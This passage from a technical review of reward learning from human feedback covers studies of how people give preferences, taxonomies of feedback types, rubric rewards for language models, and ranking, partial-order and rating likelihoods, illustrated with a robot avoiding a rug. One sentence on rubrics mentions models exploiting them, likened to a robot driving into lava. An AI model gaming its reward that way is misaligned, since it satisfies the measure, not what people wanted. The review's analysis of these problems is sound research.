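| Training, same game | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
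| Changing the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Without any intervention, regret predicted people's answers better than summed reward in all four control groups, which supports the earlier study. Showing people the summed reward or regret had a large effect in both cases. Training people in either quantity worked in the same game, but only training in summed reward carried over to a new game, set in space with different payoffs. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate in the new game and were less confident in their calculations. Changing the question helped only with summed reward. The paper's summary table lists a non-significant improvement in accuracy for the regret question, but the figures show a small fall. The significance tests treat answers as independent, although each person gave about 50, so the results from groups of nine or ten people are less certain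 than the p-values suggest.

The researchers also tried changing the question in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place. There they tested a third model, which scores a segment by how much the van's prospects actually changed, luck included. The question for this model, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", raised its accuracy only from 68% to 69%, and by another measure moved people significantly towards regret instead. The question about decision-making lowered the regret model's accuracy from 66% to 61%. Designers evidently can't assume that a question will have its intended effect.

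Most of the interventions led to better learned rewards, even training in regret before the new game, which had barely changed people's answers. The exception was training in summed reward in the original game. People followed the model closely, but the robot often learned a poor reward function, at least partly because the data contained too few segments that ended early. Adding 50 simulated preferences involving such segments improved the results. Even when people follow summed reward, their preferences can leave parts of the reward function undetermined.

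One objection is that this shapes the person to suit the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. That's a fair description of their experiments, where participants judged by payoffs they had been taught. But many people trained in summed reward in the original game were apparently following a rule they didn't fully accept. That group rated its agreement with the rule at only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained in regret.

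This is harder to defend when people are judging by their own values. An owner who has learned to count only what happens in the clip would call P and Q equal while still preferring P. That answer is useful if the robot's learning algorithm accounts for the training but misleading otherwise, so anyone who reuses the data needs to know what the owner learned. Preferences collected without training aren't necessarily neutral, though. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that people change their answers when they believe they are teaching an AI system, and even the question "Which path do you prefer?" leaves people to decide what to judge.

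Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of preference. For example, winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing it, even though buying the ticket was a bad decision. A robot could learn from both kinds if each answer were labeled with the question the person had answered, but they leave this for future work.

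## Taxonomies of feedback, 2020 to 2026

A designer could record many details with a label, including the question the person was answering, whether they volunteered the label, how much behaviour it covers and what they could have done instead. Since 2020, researchers have used different sets of these details to classify feedback. Some schemes are for people who design interfaces and others are for people who write learning algorithms, and the schemes differ even on how to classify a press of a stop button.

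### Options and groundings

In their 2020 formalism, Jeon and colleagues classify feedback by whether its options are explicit or implicit, and by whether its grounding is the identity or something the designer has to construct. Comparisons and demonstrations both use the identity grounding, but only comparisons have explicit options. Praise and punishment also have explicit options, but their grounding is constructed. Pushes, stops, instructions, proxy rewards and the state of the room have implicit options and constructed groundings.

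This classification shows where an inference could go wrong, since the robot may misjudge implicit options and a constructed grounding may not match what the person meant. Both problems affect pushes but not comparisons. The classification doesn't cover practical questions about collecting feedback, such as whether to ask for it or wait for it, how long a clip to show, or how soon people will tire.

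### Nine dimensions of a label

In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues approach feedback from the collecting side. They started with 18 papers on language feedback and revised their categories as they read more, ending with a survey of 141 papers from 2008 to 2024. The result is a taxonomy with nine dimensions, three each for the person, the interface and the model:

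| Dimension | Centred on | What it describes | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Person | What the person is trying to do | Evaluate, instruct, describe, or nothing (a grimace) |
| Expression form | Person | Whether the person gives the feedback deliberately | Explicit (a button), implicit (a gesture or remark) |
| Engagement | Person | Who starts the exchange | Proactive (the person), reactive (the system asks) |
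| Target relation | Interface | Whether the feedback compares things | Absolute, relative |
| Content level | Interface | How abstract the feedback is | A particular behaviour, a feature, or information about the context ("my eyesight is bad") |
| Target actuality | Interface | Whether the person has seen the behaviour | Observed, hypothetical |
| Temporal granularity | Model | How much behaviour the feedback covers | One state or action, a segment, an episode, behaviour in general |
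| Choice set size | Model | How many values the label can take | Two, several, infinitely many |
| Exclusivity | Model | Whether there are other sources of feedback | Single, mixed |

The paper also lists seven qualities of good feedback. For the person, feedback should be expressive, so that they can convey what they intend, and easy to give. Designers can assess both with standard usability measures such as satisfaction ratings, workload surveys and response times. For the interface, feedback should be definite, meaning the system can account for how uncertain the measurement and the person were. It should also be independent of context, such as the person's earlier ratings or the policy they have been watching. For the model, feedback should be precise (the person gives the same answer when asked again), unbiased (free of systematic error) and informative (it improves the reward model).

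These qualities often conflict. Demonstrations let people express a lot, but they take effort, and Metz, Lindner and colleagues expect them to vary widely because the person chooses from a vast number of possible action sequences. They expect comparisons of observed behaviour to be the most consistent. These are expectations rather than measurements, but designers can still use them. They can add a confidence slider to get more definite labels, or offer fewer options to get more precise ones.

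The taxonomy comes with some mathematics. A translation algorithm φ turns a raw measurement m, such as a click or a sentence, into a target T and a feedback value:

$$\phi : m \to (T, r_{fb}).$$

The target is a set of states and actions, and the paper relates it to Jeon and colleagues' grounding function. For a spoken remark, φ could be a program that classifies its sentiment as −1, 0 or +1. For relative feedback, the value is an ordering of several targets instead of a number.

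For a demonstration, though, this format leaves out the alternatives. If the owner of the rug robot demonstrates path B, φ assigns B a value of 1, meaning optimal. A robot that fits its reward model to this value learns nothing about the rug, because the value doesn't include path A, which the owner rejected.

### Which labels can train a reward model alone

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann and colleagues classify feedback by six attributes. Arity is the number of behaviours the person judges at once. Involvement is whether the person watches the behaviour, produces it or shares control with the robot. The other four (granularity, abstraction, intent and explicitness) resemble dimensions in the table above. Both schemes grew out of RLHF-Blender, which Metz, Lindner and others released in 2023 as a configurable interface for collecting several kinds of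 feedback, so the resemblance isn't independent support for either scheme.

The survey's main contribution is to sort feedback by whether it can train a reward model without help. Seven classes can:

- critique, which judges a single behaviour
- comparisons, including rankings
- inter-temporal feedback, which compares moments within one run, for example by drawing the reward as a curve while watching a recording
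- proxy rewards
- social behaviour, such as facial reactions
- improvements, which include corrections made afterwards and interventions made while the robot is acting
- natural language

Two further classes, emergency stops and importance labels, only supplement these. Importance labels mark the parts of an image that mattered to the person's judgement. The last two classes teach the model how to represent behaviour before it learns any reward. In a feature trace, a person demonstrates a feature, such as the distance to a fragile object, steadily increasing or decreasing. In a similarity query, they say which two of three trajectories are most alike.

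Kaufmann and colleagues count stops as supplementary because they are infrequent and contain little information. A stop can be informative, though. Under Jeon and colleagues' model, a stop after the first move in the rug example was stronger evidence of a high penalty than a comparison was. Stops will still be infrequent for a robot that people rarely need to stop.

The survey also distinguishes literal from pedagogical intent, which affects what a learner should infer from feedback. A person with literal intent is just trying to get a good outcome, as when they stop a robot to save a vase. A person with pedagogical intent is trying to teach, so they may choose the most informative behaviour even if it isn't the best. According to the survey, Milli and Dragan found in 2020 that a learner does worse if it treats literal feedback as teaching than if it treats teaching as literal feedback, so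 assuming literal intent is the safer default.

### Six types and their losses

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, wanted to generate several kinds of feedback by computer and train a reward model on each. They defined six types:

| Type | What the person provides | What the label stands for | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a segment | That segment, whatever the score | Squared error |
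| Comparison | Which of two segments is better, or that they are equal | The preferred segment | Cross-entropy |
| Demonstration | An example of the best behaviour | The demonstrated behaviour | Cross-entropy, against random behaviour |
| Correction | A better version of a segment | The corrected segment | Cross-entropy, against the original |
| Description | A value for states and actions with certain features | All state-action pairs with those features | Squared error |
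| Descriptive preference | Which of two sets of features is better | All state-action pairs with the features in question | Cross-entropy |

For example, the owner of the rug robot could describe a step onto the rug as worth −4, or express a descriptive preference for bare floor over rug.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues give each type of feedback a choice set and a grounding function in Jeon and colleagues' notation, but these don't always match the loss used in training. For ratings, every score has the same grounding, so the Boltzmann rule would make all ten scores equally likely. The reward model learns from ratings only through the squared error, which treats the score as the segment's return. For comparisons, the choice set doesn't include the answer "equal", and the simulations leave out pairs with similar returns.

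The choice set for corrections also does not match the paper's constraint and loss. The set contains every change the person could have made to the segment, so if the person never errs, the Boltzmann rule implies that the corrected segment is at least as good as every alternative, as in a demonstration. But the constraint and loss require only that the correction be better than the original, which Jeon and colleagues call an improvement.

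For demonstrations, the choice set again contains every trajectory, but the loss compares the demonstration only with random behaviour. In the experiments, this worked better than comparing it with other suboptimal behaviour. In the rug example, however, if the random behaviour happens to miss the rug, the robot learns that path B is better than aimless wandering but learns nothing about the rug.

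Collecting feedback labels has been easier than deciding what they imply about rewards. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues published Uni-RLHF, a platform that describes five kinds of feedback. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues point out that Yuan's group collected labelled datasets for only two of them, and that neither Uni-RLHF nor RLHF-Blender came with a study of how to learn rewards from such varied feedback.

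### Four labels under four schemes

The schemes agree about pairwise preferences and little else:

| Label | Options and grounding (2020) | Nine dimensions (2024) | Survey classes (2023) | Six types (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | Explicit options, identity grounding | Evaluative, explicit, relative, observed, two values | Comparison (primary) | Comparison |
| Ranking of segments | No entry | Evaluative, explicit, relative, observed, several values | Comparison (primary) | Comparison, but the formula covers only pairs |
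| Correction by pushing the arm | Implicit options, constructed grounding | Instructive, relative, infinitely many values, both observed and hypothetical | Improvement (primary), unary | Correction |
| Stop | Implicit options, constructed grounding | Two values, otherwise unclassified | Emergency stop (supplementary), implicit, unary | No entry |

Corrections are hard to classify because they involve two trajectories, one the person watched and one they imagined. The nine-dimension taxonomy classifies them as relative, while the survey classifies them as unary but notes that they could count as comparisons. The taxonomy also lists corrections as feedback on observed behaviour in one place and states in another that the person has to imagine a hypothetical sequence. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither settles whether the robot should compare the corrected path with its original plan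 or with the paths that every other possible push would have produced.

The nine-dimension taxonomy and the survey disagree about stops because they define "explicit" differently. In the taxonomy, pressing the stop button is explicit because the system can read it directly, and a spoken remark is implicit because a model has to interpret it. In the survey, a remark is explicit because the person means it as feedback, and a stop is implicit because the person only wants the robot to stop. The survey also classifies a stop as feedback on a whole episode, although people usually press the button before the episode ends.

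The formal schemes are incomplete for rankings. Kaufmann and colleagues define the choice set as all possible orders of the trajectories and say that a grounding function is easy to find, but they do not specify one.

A learner couldn't work out what a label implies from these descriptions alone, even if they were perfect. The three stop models compared earlier lead to different conclusions about the rug from the same press because they assume the person has different options and assign different probabilities to them. None of the nine dimensions records the options or their probabilities. The closest is choice set size, which gives only the number of options.

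Researchers who need to compute something from a label go back to the 2020 scheme. When Kaufmann and colleagues explain in their own survey how to train a reward model, they define a choice set and a grounding function for stops and hardly use the six attributes. Larian and colleagues measured how far each kind of feedback narrows down the reward, and they also define each kind by its options, grounding and likelihood.

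The descriptive dimensions, such as engagement, can still help a designer notice that an option is missing from the choice set. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's users are satisfied. If 2% of them press thumbs-up, while 20% of the dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, about 53% of the labels will be negative. A learner that considers only the two buttons would infer that most users dislike the answers. To avoid this, the designer has to add silence to the choice set and estimate how often each group stays silent. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* notes that silence may mean agreement and recommends weighting volunteered feedback accordingly, but setting the weight requires a model of how users choose between the buttons and silence.

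*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets a person correct a robot by moving something in the scene instead of pushing the robot, which earlier work on corrections did not allow. None of the six types fits this feedback well, because the taxonomy defines a correction as a change to the robot's trajectory. Jeon and colleagues' formalism can handle it if trajectories include the state of the room. Suppose the robot is about to take path A and the owner rolls up the rug. The grounding function maps moving the rug to path A across bare floor, which returns 6. It maps leaving the rug in place to path A across the rug, which returns 6 minus twice the penalty. If the effort of rolling up the rug counts as a loss of 2 for the owner, the robot learns exactly as much about the penalty as when the owner chooses path B over path A.

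### What trains language models now

Comparisons remain the standard human label for language models. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call reinforcement learning from human feedback the dominant way to align them with people's preferences. Developers also use constitutions (fixed lists of principles), process supervision (scores for individual reasoning steps) and rubrics (lists of criteria for judging an answer). According to *RubricHub* (2026), early methods relied on human comparisons, and later ones added rewards that a computer can verify, such as whether code passes its tests. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks that have no correct answer to check against.

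The reward from a rubric is a weighted sum of scores on its criteria:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_k w_k\, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and s is the score on criterion c_k, usually from another language model. In the nine-dimension taxonomy, a rubric is descriptive feedback about features. In Jeon and colleagues' scheme, it is a proxy reward, so a learner should treat it as evidence about what its writer wanted. Training normally takes it literally. Shan and Shao describe the exploitation of rubrics as overfitting to a single estimate of the criteria, which is much the same problem as the robot that drives into lava because its designer never thought to mention it.

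Shan and Shao's taxonomy runs from fixed principles through rubrics for particular prompts to rubrics that change during training. They present it in Bayesian terms, with a constitution as the prior over criteria and a rubric for a given prompt as the posterior. However, the prior is updated on the prompt rather than on anything a person chose, so the scheme doesn't supply a likelihood for human feedback. Shan and Shao also warn that some of the systems they cover only resemble Bayesian inference, because those systems lack an explicit prior, likelihood and model of the observations.

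Rubric-based feedback often still depends on preference data. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write a rubric and another to judge two answers by it. Both models receive a reward when the judge picks the answer that a preference dataset marks as better.

Written feedback is harder to classify because its effect depends on when the system uses it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) separates language that defines a task, guides a model while it works, or changes the model's weights. (It calls the first a "grounding signal", which is unrelated to grounding functions.) An error message can help a coding agent fix its current program without changing the model's weights. If developers later train the model on the failed and successful attempts, the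 same message contributes to a lasting change in the weights.

Chatbot users also give feedback in their ordinary replies. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sorts this feedback into five classes from earlier work: praising the answer, rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for clarification. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) specifies how each reply affects training. A judge model scores the user's reply several times as +1, −1 or 0, and the majority score becomes the reward. If the reply also contains a usable correction, the judge condenses it into a hint that guides the training word by word. For example, "Thanks, looks good" produces only a reward, while an error message that points to a specific line can produce both a reward and a hint.

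*DMA* (2025) does something similar for a system that retrieves documents before answering. A thumbs-up for a document becomes a yes-or-no label, copying or regenerating an answer contributes to a score for the list of documents behind it, and a choice between two answers becomes a preference between their lists. This last step is effectively a grounding, though the paper doesn't call it one, because the user compared answers and may never have looked at the lists. To make the inference from answers to lists plausible, the system generates both answers with the same model, prompt and random seed, so that only the documents differ.

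## 2025 and 2026: rankings, partial orders and ratings

The 2020 formalism models a label as the choice of one option over all the others, but some labels don't have that form. For example, the owner of the rug robot might show it two good routes, rank three runs from best to worst, point to one run as a bad example or give a run 7 out of 10. Brown and colleagues note that a single Boltzmann choice can't encode several winners, a ranking or a bad example. In August 2025, they proposed a model that can encode all three by extending a much older model of rankings.

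### Rankings as repeated choices

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best item from the whole set, then the best of what remains, and so on until one item is left. Each pick follows the Boltzmann rule, so the probability of a ranking with τ₁ first and τ_K last is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \succ \dots \succ \tau_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau_k))}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp(\beta R(\tau_j))},$$

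where R is the return. With two items, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the owner ranks path A, path B and a run that the robot halted after one move across bare floor. With a rug penalty of 3, their returns are 0, 4 and −1. At β = 0.5, the owner picks B first with probability 0.82 and then prefers A to the halted run with probability 0.62, so the ranking "B, A, halted" has probability 0.51.

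*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and includes a version for ranked answers based on this formula. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses the same formula to train a reward model for simulated robots on rankings from a vision-language model. That method collects only one new trajectory per round, because a physical robot can't easily return to the same starting state to try several alternatives.

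Rankings can also reveal disagreement that doesn't show up in comparisons. Suppose two people share the robot, and one ranks the runs "A, B, halted" while the other ranks them "halted, B, A". If the robot gets one comparison at a time and doesn't know who is answering, every pair splits evenly, just as it would with one person who has no preference. But the two people never rank B first, whereas an indifferent person would rank it first a third of the time.

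*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) handles this with a mixture of Plackett–Luce models. Each person, or each mood of one person, has a reward function R_m and supplies an unknown share α_m of the rankings:

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(R_m(\tau_k))}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp(R_m(\tau_j))}.$$

The robot infers both the reward functions and the shares. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, the shelf for cooked meals has some space, and the shelf for toys has plenty. People disagree about which shelf is best, and a robot that fits one reward function to all their answers is likely to fail.

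*ResponseRank* (2025) ranks a person's comparisons by how strong each preference is. It gives each comparison a Plackett–Luce score equal to the difference in utility between its two answers. It also adds an imaginary item with a score of 0 at the bottom of the ranking, which pushes every difference to be positive.

For the rug robot, such a label might say that the owner prefers B to both other runs, and that the preference for B over the halted run is stronger than the preference for B over A. With β at 0.5 and equal initial beliefs, the robot's beliefs in penalties of 0, 3 and 6 become 0.29, 0.62 and 0.09. A penalty of 6 is unlikely because it would make A by far the worst run, and the preference for B over A would then be the stronger one. Two ordinary comparisons of the same runs leave 6 as the most likely penalty.

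### Partial orders

A full ranking requires the person to compare everything. Brown and colleagues call their model reward-rational partial orderings. In a partial order, some pairs may remain uncompared. For each item, the model imagines that the person chose it from a set containing the item itself and everything ranked below it. The likelihood of the order is the product of these choices:

$$P(< \mid R) = \prod_{i} \frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau_i))}{\exp(\beta R(\tau_i)) + \sum_{k:\, \tau_k < \tau_i} \exp(\beta R(\tau_k))}.$$

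An item with nothing below it contributes a factor of 1. If the order ranks every item, the formula is the Plackett–Luce model. If the order only places one item above all the others, the formula is the one for a single choice in the 2020 formalism.

Suppose the owner ranks path B above both path A and the halted run but doesn't compare those two. With a penalty of 3, the likelihood is

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{0} + e^{-0.5}} = 0.82.$$

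Recording the same judgement as two separate pair labels gives 0.88 × 0.92 = 0.81. The table compares both with the full ranking:

| Label | Likelihood if p = 0 | If p = 3 | If p = 6 | Belief in p = 0, 3, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B above A and the halted run (partial order) | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.13, 0.41, 0.46 |
| B over A, and B over the halted run (two pair labels) | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.13, 0.41, 0.46 |
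| B, then A, then the halted run (full ranking) | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.31, 0.61, 0.08 |

The full ranking gives the robot much more information than the partial order. An owner with a penalty of 6 would rather see the robot halt than cross the rug, so ranking A above the halted run makes that penalty unlikely. The partial order leaves open whether the owner prefers A to the halted run, which is right if the owner never considered the question.

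The partial order and the pair labels barely differ here, but the gap grows with the number of runs. If the owner has no preferences, the chance that they pick B as the best of 21 runs is 1 in 21, while the chance that B wins 20 independent comparisons is about one in a million. Splitting one judgement into 20 labels therefore makes it look like far stronger evidence than it is.

Partial orders also allow several winners. Suppose the owner demonstrates both path B and a second detour that also returns 4. If each demonstration is treated as a choice from all four runs, each has a probability of 0.45, and the two together have a probability of 0.20. Even for a faultless owner, the joint probability is only 0.25, because choosing one detour counts as rejecting the other. This biases the robot towards rewards that make the two detours equally good. The partial order ranks each detour above A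 and the halted run but doesn't compare the detours with each other. Its likelihood is 0.82² = 0.67, or 1 for a faultless owner, and it doesn't favour rewards that make the detours equal.

Partial orders handle bad examples less well. If the owner marks the halted run as bad, the order puts both A and B above it. The model treats this as two choices, A over the halted run (0.62) and B over the halted run (0.92), and multiplies their probabilities to get 0.58. The Plackett–Luce model gives a probability of 0.61 that the halted run comes last. The partial-order products for the three possible worst runs add up to 0.92, so they aren't true probabilities, and the gap from 1 changes with the reward function.

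The overcounting also returns, because a good example ranked above 20 runs counts as one choice from 21 options, while a bad example ranked below 20 runs counts as 20 separate comparisons. If the owner has no preferences, the good example has a likelihood of 1 in 21 and the bad one about 1 in a million.

Brown and colleagues limit the damage by dividing the training loss from each source of data by a factor that grows with the number of terms, then weighting the sources by the size of their datasets. Because the agent can produce any number of runs, they tie the weight of those runs to another source, such as the positive demonstrations. Part of the balancing between signals is therefore a design choice, as it was before 2020.

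### What a low loss guarantees

Brown and colleagues prove that if the loss is low enough, the learned reward function agrees with every pair that the person ranked. The loss is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, which works out as

$$L = \sum_i \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k:\, \tau_k < \tau_i} \exp\big(-\beta\,(R(\tau_i) - R(\tau_k))\big)\Big).$$

No term in this sum is negative. Suppose the person ranked b above a, but the learned reward reverses or ties them, so that R(b) ≤ R(a). The exponential for that pair is at least 1, so the term for b is at least log 2. The total loss is therefore at least log 2, or about 0.69. So if the loss is below log 2, the learned reward doesn't reverse or tie any ranked pair.

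The same argument gives a minimum margin for any loss L:

$$R(b) - R(a) \ge -\frac{1}{\beta} \log(e^{L} - 1).$$

With a penalty of 3, the order that puts B above A and the halted run has a loss of 0.20. At β = 0.5, this guarantees that B beats each of the others by at least 3.05, and the actual margins are 4 and 5. Brown and colleagues add a term to the loss that penalizes rewards that jump from one step to the next, but the guarantee still holds because that term is never negative.

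The guarantee concerns the total loss over all labels, so it rarely applies to large datasets. Twenty comparisons in which the owner always picks B over A have a total loss of 2.5 under a penalty of 3, well above log 2, even though the reward ranks every pair correctly. Real feedback also usually contains contradictions. If the owner picks B once and A once, no reward function can bring the total loss below 2 log 2.

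The theorem is more useful for comparing ways to encode several demonstrations. Brown and colleagues consider two simpler likelihoods based on the 2020 formalism. The first is the probability that the person would pick any of the demonstrations over the agent's runs, and the second compares the average return of the demonstrations with that of the agent's runs. Both can have a low loss even when a demonstration scores far below the agent's own behaviour.

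For example, a reward model might give path B a return of 20, the second detour −10 and the halted run 0. With β at 1, the loss is nearly zero under the first alternative and 0.007 under the second. Under the partial order it is 10, because the model ranks the second detour below the halted run when it should rank it above.

This could trap a robot that has to discover a mediocre behaviour on its way to a good one. If the mediocre behaviour has a lower reward than the robot's current behaviour, the robot never reaches the good one. A further flaw of the first alternative is that each training step raises each demonstration's score in proportion to how highly the model already scores it, so a random difference at the start of training reinforces itself.

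### Partial orders and the 2020 groundings

Brown and colleagues compare their encodings with the groundings of Jeon and colleagues for each kind of feedback:

| Feedback | 2020 formalism | Partial order | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | One trajectory chosen over another | The preferred one above the other | Yes |
| Positive demonstration | Chosen from all possible trajectories | Above every recorded run of the agent | Yes |
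| Negative demonstration | No entry | Below every recorded run of the agent | Yes |
| Ranked demonstrations | No entry | The ranking itself | Yes |
| Improvement | The improved trajectory chosen over the original | The same | No |
| Stop | The halted run chosen over the full plan | The same | No |
| Credit assignment | One segment chosen from all those of equal length | The same | No |
| Praise and punishment | What the robot did against what the person expected | Every praised run above every punished one | No |
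| Proxy reward | The behaviour it produces in training against that of other proxies | The agent's runs in the order of their proxy reward | No |
| Correction | The bent path against those from other pushes | No entry | |
| Instruction | The average consistent trajectory against those of other instructions | No entry | |
| State of the world | The average past against those of other states | No entry | |

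Brown and colleagues call the encodings outside their own experiments "speculative and not yet empirically validated". The three missing entries, which are corrections, instructions and the state of the world, all depend on trajectories that nobody recorded, whereas Brown and colleagues rank only recorded ones. This restriction removes the intractable sum over all possible trajectories from the likelihood of a demonstration. But their entry for stops doesn't follow it, because it ranks the halted run above a plan that the robot never finished.

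This encoding of praise doesn't require knowing what the person expected, but it assumes that people judge every run by the same standard. Participants in MacGlashan and colleagues' study didn't, since they rewarded or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before. Praise alone is also uninformative under this encoding, because the order needs at least one punished run to compare with the praised ones.

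The encoding of proxy rewards could undo the caution of inverse reward design. Suppose again that the owner wrote the reward function in a room without a rug and did not include the rug in the function. If the agent's recorded runs come from a room with a rug, the proxy ranks path A above path B. At β = 0.5, the robot's probability that the rug is harmless rises to 0.85, although the owner never considered whether it was. Inverse reward design leaves that probability at one third. A designer could avoid the problem by ranking only runs from the room the owner had in mind.

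Brown and colleagues assume that a positive demonstration is better than anything the agent ever does, which becomes false once the agent matches the demonstrator. Ibarz and colleagues made the same assumption in their automatic labels, and it hurt performance in Breakout. In one of Brown and colleagues' test environments, the agent's runs could easily be as bad as the negative demonstrations, so they ranked the positive demonstrations above both but did not rank the agent's runs against the negative demonstrations.

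### LEOPARD

Brown and colleagues used this model to build LEOPARD, an algorithm that learns from preferences and from positive and negative demonstrations, with or without rankings. In each of eight rounds, the agent acts, and the algorithm collects preferences between clips of the agent's behaviour and trains a neural network on the combined loss. The agent then trains on the new reward. Each preference forms its own partial order, so contradictory preferences don't make the model inconsistent. The demonstrations normally form one large order, with positive examples at the top, the agent's runs in the middle and negative examples at the bottom.

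They tested LEOPARD in four simulated environments and repeated every experiment with 16 random seeds. In Half Cheetah and Ant, a robot has to run; in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land; and in Cliff Walking, an agent has to cross a grid without falling off a cliff.

All the feedback was synthetic. A program chose between clips by the Boltzmann rule, and the positive demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward. The negative demonstrations came from agents trained to get as little reward as possible, so they are probably worse than most failed attempts by a person. In Cliff Walking, the program judged clips partly by how close the agent was to the goal, to imitate human intuition. Knox and colleagues' study of human preferences supports departing from summed reward in this direction.

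There were two baselines. Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences (AILP) learns from demonstrations and preferences together. The other baseline learns a reward from demonstrations with a neural version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (DeepIRL) and then refines it with preferences. For both, the table shows the best result from several training lengths:

| Feedback | Method | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
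|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences and positive demonstrations | LEOPARD | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| | AILP | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| | DeepIRL, then preferences | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| Positive demonstrations only | LEOPARD | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| | AILP | −45 | 554 | −100 | 555 |
| | DeepIRL | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |

LEOPARD won by a wide margin in every environment when trained on both kinds of feedback. With demonstrations alone, it won in three environments. DeepIRL had a higher average in Cliff Walking, but the standard errors (199 for LEOPARD and 102 for DeepIRL) are too large to tell which did better.

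LEOPARD's margins with mixed feedback partly reflect how badly the baselines handled it. On Ant, DeepIRL scored 1,780 from demonstrations alone but −766 when preferences replaced half of them. The researchers also based the amount of feedback on how much LEOPARD needed to do moderately well, so the other methods might catch up if given more.

The Cliff Walking averages exclude very poor runs, defined as those scoring below −3,000 in any round after the first. With both kinds of feedback, this removed 2 of LEOPARD's 16 runs. It removed 7 of the 16 runs behind the best DeepIRL result, so including all the runs would probably have widened LEOPARD's lead.

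The researchers also varied the kinds of feedback that LEOPARD received, while keeping the total amount roughly constant:

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Positive demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Preferences and positive demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Positive and negative demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
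| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

No combination of feedback types was best in every environment. Positive demonstrations alone did best in Lunar Lander and Ant, and preferences with positive demonstrations did best in Half Cheetah. According to the paper's text, the full mixture scored highest in Cliff Walking, but in its table of final scores, positive and negative demonstrations together scored higher (883 against 514).

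Including negative demonstrations lowered the score in Half Cheetah and Ant. They replaced some of the positive demonstrations, so the experiment can't show whether they did harm or were just less useful than the ones they replaced. Negative demonstrations might help more in a task like Cliff Walking, where one particular mistake carries a large penalty.

### Ratings as numbers

A rating such as "7 out of 10" applies to one run and doesn't rank it against any other. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues ground every possible score for a run to that same run, so a Boltzmann choice over scores would teach the robot nothing. They instead fit the reward model to the scores by squared-error regression.

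This kind of regression is equivalent to assuming that the score is the return plus normally distributed noise. It treats the numbers on the rating form as amounts of reward.

Suppose the owner rates path A as "neutral" on a scale of bad, neutral and good. If the form records this as 2 out of 3, regression selects the penalty that brings path A's return closest to 2. Of the three candidates, that is a penalty of 3, which gives a return of 0. If the form instead records "neutral" as 5 out of 10, the closest match is a penalty of 0, which gives a return of 6. The owner's opinion is the same in both cases, but the choice of numbers determines whether the robot infers a penalty for the rug.

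This does less harm when ratings are the only feedback, because a neural network can learn rewards on whatever scale the rating form uses. It becomes a problem when the same reward function also has to fit other feedback, or when part of the reward is already known, such as the penalty for a move.

### Ratings as ordered categories

Baur and colleagues use only the order of the scores. They assume that the person perceives a run's return with some noise and compares it with a series of cutpoints ψ₁ < ψ₂ < … that separate one score from the next. The probability that run ξ gets a score of k or lower is

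$$P(\text{score} \le k) = F\big(\psi_k - R(\xi)\big),$$

where F is the logistic function, F(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Subtracting the same expression for k − 1 gives the probability of exactly k. The outermost cutpoints are minus and plus infinity, so every run gets some score. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, so the step from 1 to 2 can cover a larger difference in quality than the step from 4 to 5.

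Say that the owner calls a run bad if its return seems to be below −2 and good if it seems to be above 2. With a penalty of 3, path A returns 0 and the owner calls it neutral with probability F(2) − F(−2) = 0.76. With a penalty of 0 or 6, the return is 6 or −6 and the probability is only 0.02. A stricter owner might call a run good only above 7 and bad below 3. The table shows what the robot concludes from the same word, "neutral", under each model:

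| How the robot interprets "neutral" for path A | Belief in p = 0, 3, 6 |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice over scores | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Regression, with neutral recorded as 2 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
| Regression, with neutral recorded as 5 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Cutpoints at −2 and 2 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 |
| Cutpoints at 3 and 7 | 0.94, 0.06, 0.00 |

(The regression rows assume noise with a standard deviation of 1.)

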